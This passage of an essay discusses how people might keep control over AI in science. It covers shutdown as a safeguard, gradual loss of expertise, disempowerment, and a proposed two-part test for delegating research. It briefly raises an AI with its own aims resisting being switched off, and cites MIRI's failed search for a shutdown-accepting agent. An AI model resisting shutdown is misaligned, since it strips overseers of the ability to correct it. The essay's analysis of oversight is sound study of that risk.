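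The power to stop would be the most valuable protection, because it requires very little understanding. People have to notice the harm, have time to act and be able to manage without whatever they switch off. They met those conditions with CFCs. In 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. But the damage was slow, and industry found substitutes. A machine with aims of its own might also resist being switched off, which CFCs could not do. Yudkowsky reports in MIRI's list that his institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. That leaves open whether ordinary training could produce such an agent.

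The comparison with human experts shows that people can control things they don't understand, but the controls work partly because somebody does understand those things. Investigators could trace the 737 MAX crashes to software that relied on a single sensor, so regulators knew what Boeing had to change. Heidari and Mohseni give the same reason for treating dependence on AI differently from dependence on a colleague. People might be able to shut down a superintelligence that malfunctioned without ever being able to find the fault.

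### Fading skills and dependence on a few owners

People might also lose control without approving any disastrous plan. They could hand over one task after another, each for a good reason, until few of them could judge the results or take the work back.

*The Industrialization of Research*, an essay by the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot, describes how this could happen in science. A student learns from a supervisor which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result, and later teaches her own students. If an AI can do in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, universities may decide to take fewer students and buy more computing. Output rises at first, but later fewer people know enough to evaluate the AI and correct it. Hardware also becomes obsolete in three to five years, while a scientist trained in her twenties may still be teaching others 30 years later.

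This could happen quietly. Suppose 800 people can check machines' work in some field, and each generation trains half as many successors. After three generations, 100 people can check it, though nobody decided to close the field and its output never fell.

Jeannot has no data showing that universities are doing this, so for now it is a conjecture about incentives. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues share the concern in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026). They cite recent economic work on a "knowledge collapse", in which AI gives people less reason to acquire expertise and society loses the human knowledge that deeper progress requires. They call this only a possibility. They favour developing AI scientists and have built a prototype, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger.

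The evidence that AI can affect what individuals learn is better. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had help from AI were worse afterwards at explaining the concepts and fixing errors, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. Heidari and Mohseni also cite a study of radiologists reading mammograms, which suggests that seeing an AI's suggestion first can anchor a person's own judgement. People who are supposed to check an AI may therefore do it less well once they have seen its answer. These findings are about individuals over short periods, and they don't show that a whole profession will forget how to do its job, especially if its members can see the danger and keep practising.

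People have lost skills before without losing control. Few researchers, for example, work out by hand what their statistical software calculates. Heidari and Mohseni reply that some specialist or toolmaker usually kept the skills that most people gave up, and that people still judged the results of earlier tools. AI could take over both a task and the checking without anyone still understanding the work. This difference is a reason to keep some people in practice, but not everyone.

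The machines' owners could also gain great influence. Jeannot's example is the Genesis Mission, a programme the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025 to link AI systems with supercomputers and quantum technologies at 17 national laboratories. Its partners include Nvidia and OpenAI, and its goal is to double scientific productivity in ten years. Its priorities include energy, materials and biology but not climate science, an omission Jeannot blames on the politics of the government that designed the programme. He expects research outside such a programme to become slower, less visible and harder to fund. Scientists elsewhere will go on publishing papers, which the systems will absorb, but they may be unable to use the systems or check their output.

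Governments have always favoured some subjects over others, so one programme's priorities are weak evidence of anything new. A greater worry is that outsiders may be unable to contest a result because only the company that produced it has a machine that can examine it. Heidari and Mohseni suggest funding publicly governed or open models for science, which would help with access and accountability but wouldn't make the results easier for people to understand.

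Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process for society as a whole in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), which Heidari and Mohseni cite several times. This process doesn't require machines to rebel. Economies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI does more of this, those institutions will have less reason to serve them. People may also lose influence as voters and consumers, and losing it in one area may speed up the loss in others.

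The argument has some support from history. Political scientists have long argued that governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that rely on taxpayers, although they disagree about how strong the effect is. But Kulveit and his colleagues are describing a possible future, and people could respond to the early signs. Their argument doesn't depend entirely on the gap in understanding. A public that understood every machine perfectly could still lose its influence if nobody needed its labour. The gap would make it harder for people to notice that loss and work out how to reverse it.

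### When to delegate research, and what to record

Heidari and Mohseni propose a test to keep people in charge of science. It has two parts, and a research task should go to an AI only if it passes both:

- **Human understanding:** the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims by itself, and will keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

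Suppose an AI searches millions of molecules and finds a drug for heart failure. Doctors give it to 3,000 patients for three years and a placebo to another 3,000. In the placebo group 300 patients die, and in the drug group 240 die, a fifth fewer. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would turn up by chance less than once in 100 trials. Nobody can explain why the drug works or make sense of the AI's explanation.

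Whether this research passes the first part of the test depends on what "the resulting claims" are. If the claim is that the drug reduces deaths among patients like these, people can understand how the trial supports it, look for mistakes and repeat the trial. The research could therefore pass even if the AI did the search. It would fail if the AI also designed the trial, analysed the data and wrote the conclusions, and no doctor or statistician could defend them without its help. It is sensible to treat the search and the trial differently because the evidence comes from testing the drug, as it did with the antibiotics that a network picked out. But if the claim is about why the drug works, the research fails whoever ran the trial, because nobody can defend that claim.

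The second part is easier to apply. People should decide whether heart failure deserves the money more than malaria does, and whether cutting deaths by a fifth is worth a side effect such as losing the sense of taste. Heidari and Mohseni would leave these choices to people even if an AI knew their values perfectly. They compare this to an election, where an accurate prediction of the winner would not replace the vote. Human direction is meaningful here because patients know what food tastes like and can weigh losing that against a lower risk of dying.

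Heidari and Mohseni ask that a named person endorse each conclusion. She must be able to state her reasons and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. The lead doctor on the heart drug could cite the 60 deaths it seems to have prevented. A minister with the drought plan could say only that the machine recommends it and has been right before. Her endorsement would technically meet the requirement, but it would give the public little evidence about whether the plan was safe.

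Labels are meant to record what people do and don't understand. The paper on the drug would say that the result is verified and that no human can explain it. If another team used the drug in a combined treatment, they would have to say in their paper that the treatment relied on a finding nobody understands. Heart specialists could then count how many of their treatments have this status and decide how many they are willing to accept. If 40 of their 50 newest treatments had it, they would know how much they depended on machines, which they might not notice by looking at one drug at a time.

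This takes little effort and is very probably worth doing, but a doctor would need more than the word "verified". She would learn from it that the drug passed a trial, but not that the trial lasted three years and included nobody over 80. Without an explanation, those limits are the best guide she has, so the label should include them. It should also name whoever has checked any claim that people understand the drug. Heidari and Mohseni think that others can catch a false claim of understanding by asking the researchers to explain the result without AI. That would expose bluffing, but it works less well when researchers sincerely but wrongly believe they understand, unless the questions include cases where a mistaken explanation gives the wrong answer.

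Whether patients live or die is evidence about the heart drug that doesn't depend on the AI's predictions. There is no such evidence for the drought plan. No scientist could defend or contest its forecast, so the research behind it fails the first part of the test. But the stakes in a severe drought might well be high enough for Heidari and Mohseni's emergency exception, which suspends that part.

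The emergencies in which people are most likely to use the exception are therefore often those where a mistake would do the most damage. Heidari and Mohseni still require human direction in these cases, but ministers who can't foresee the effects of a choice have little basis for making it. It would be safer to also require that people can stop whatever the research leads them to try and reverse most of its effects. They could then seed the clouds over one small region for a season, if scientists had independent reason to think the effects would stay there.
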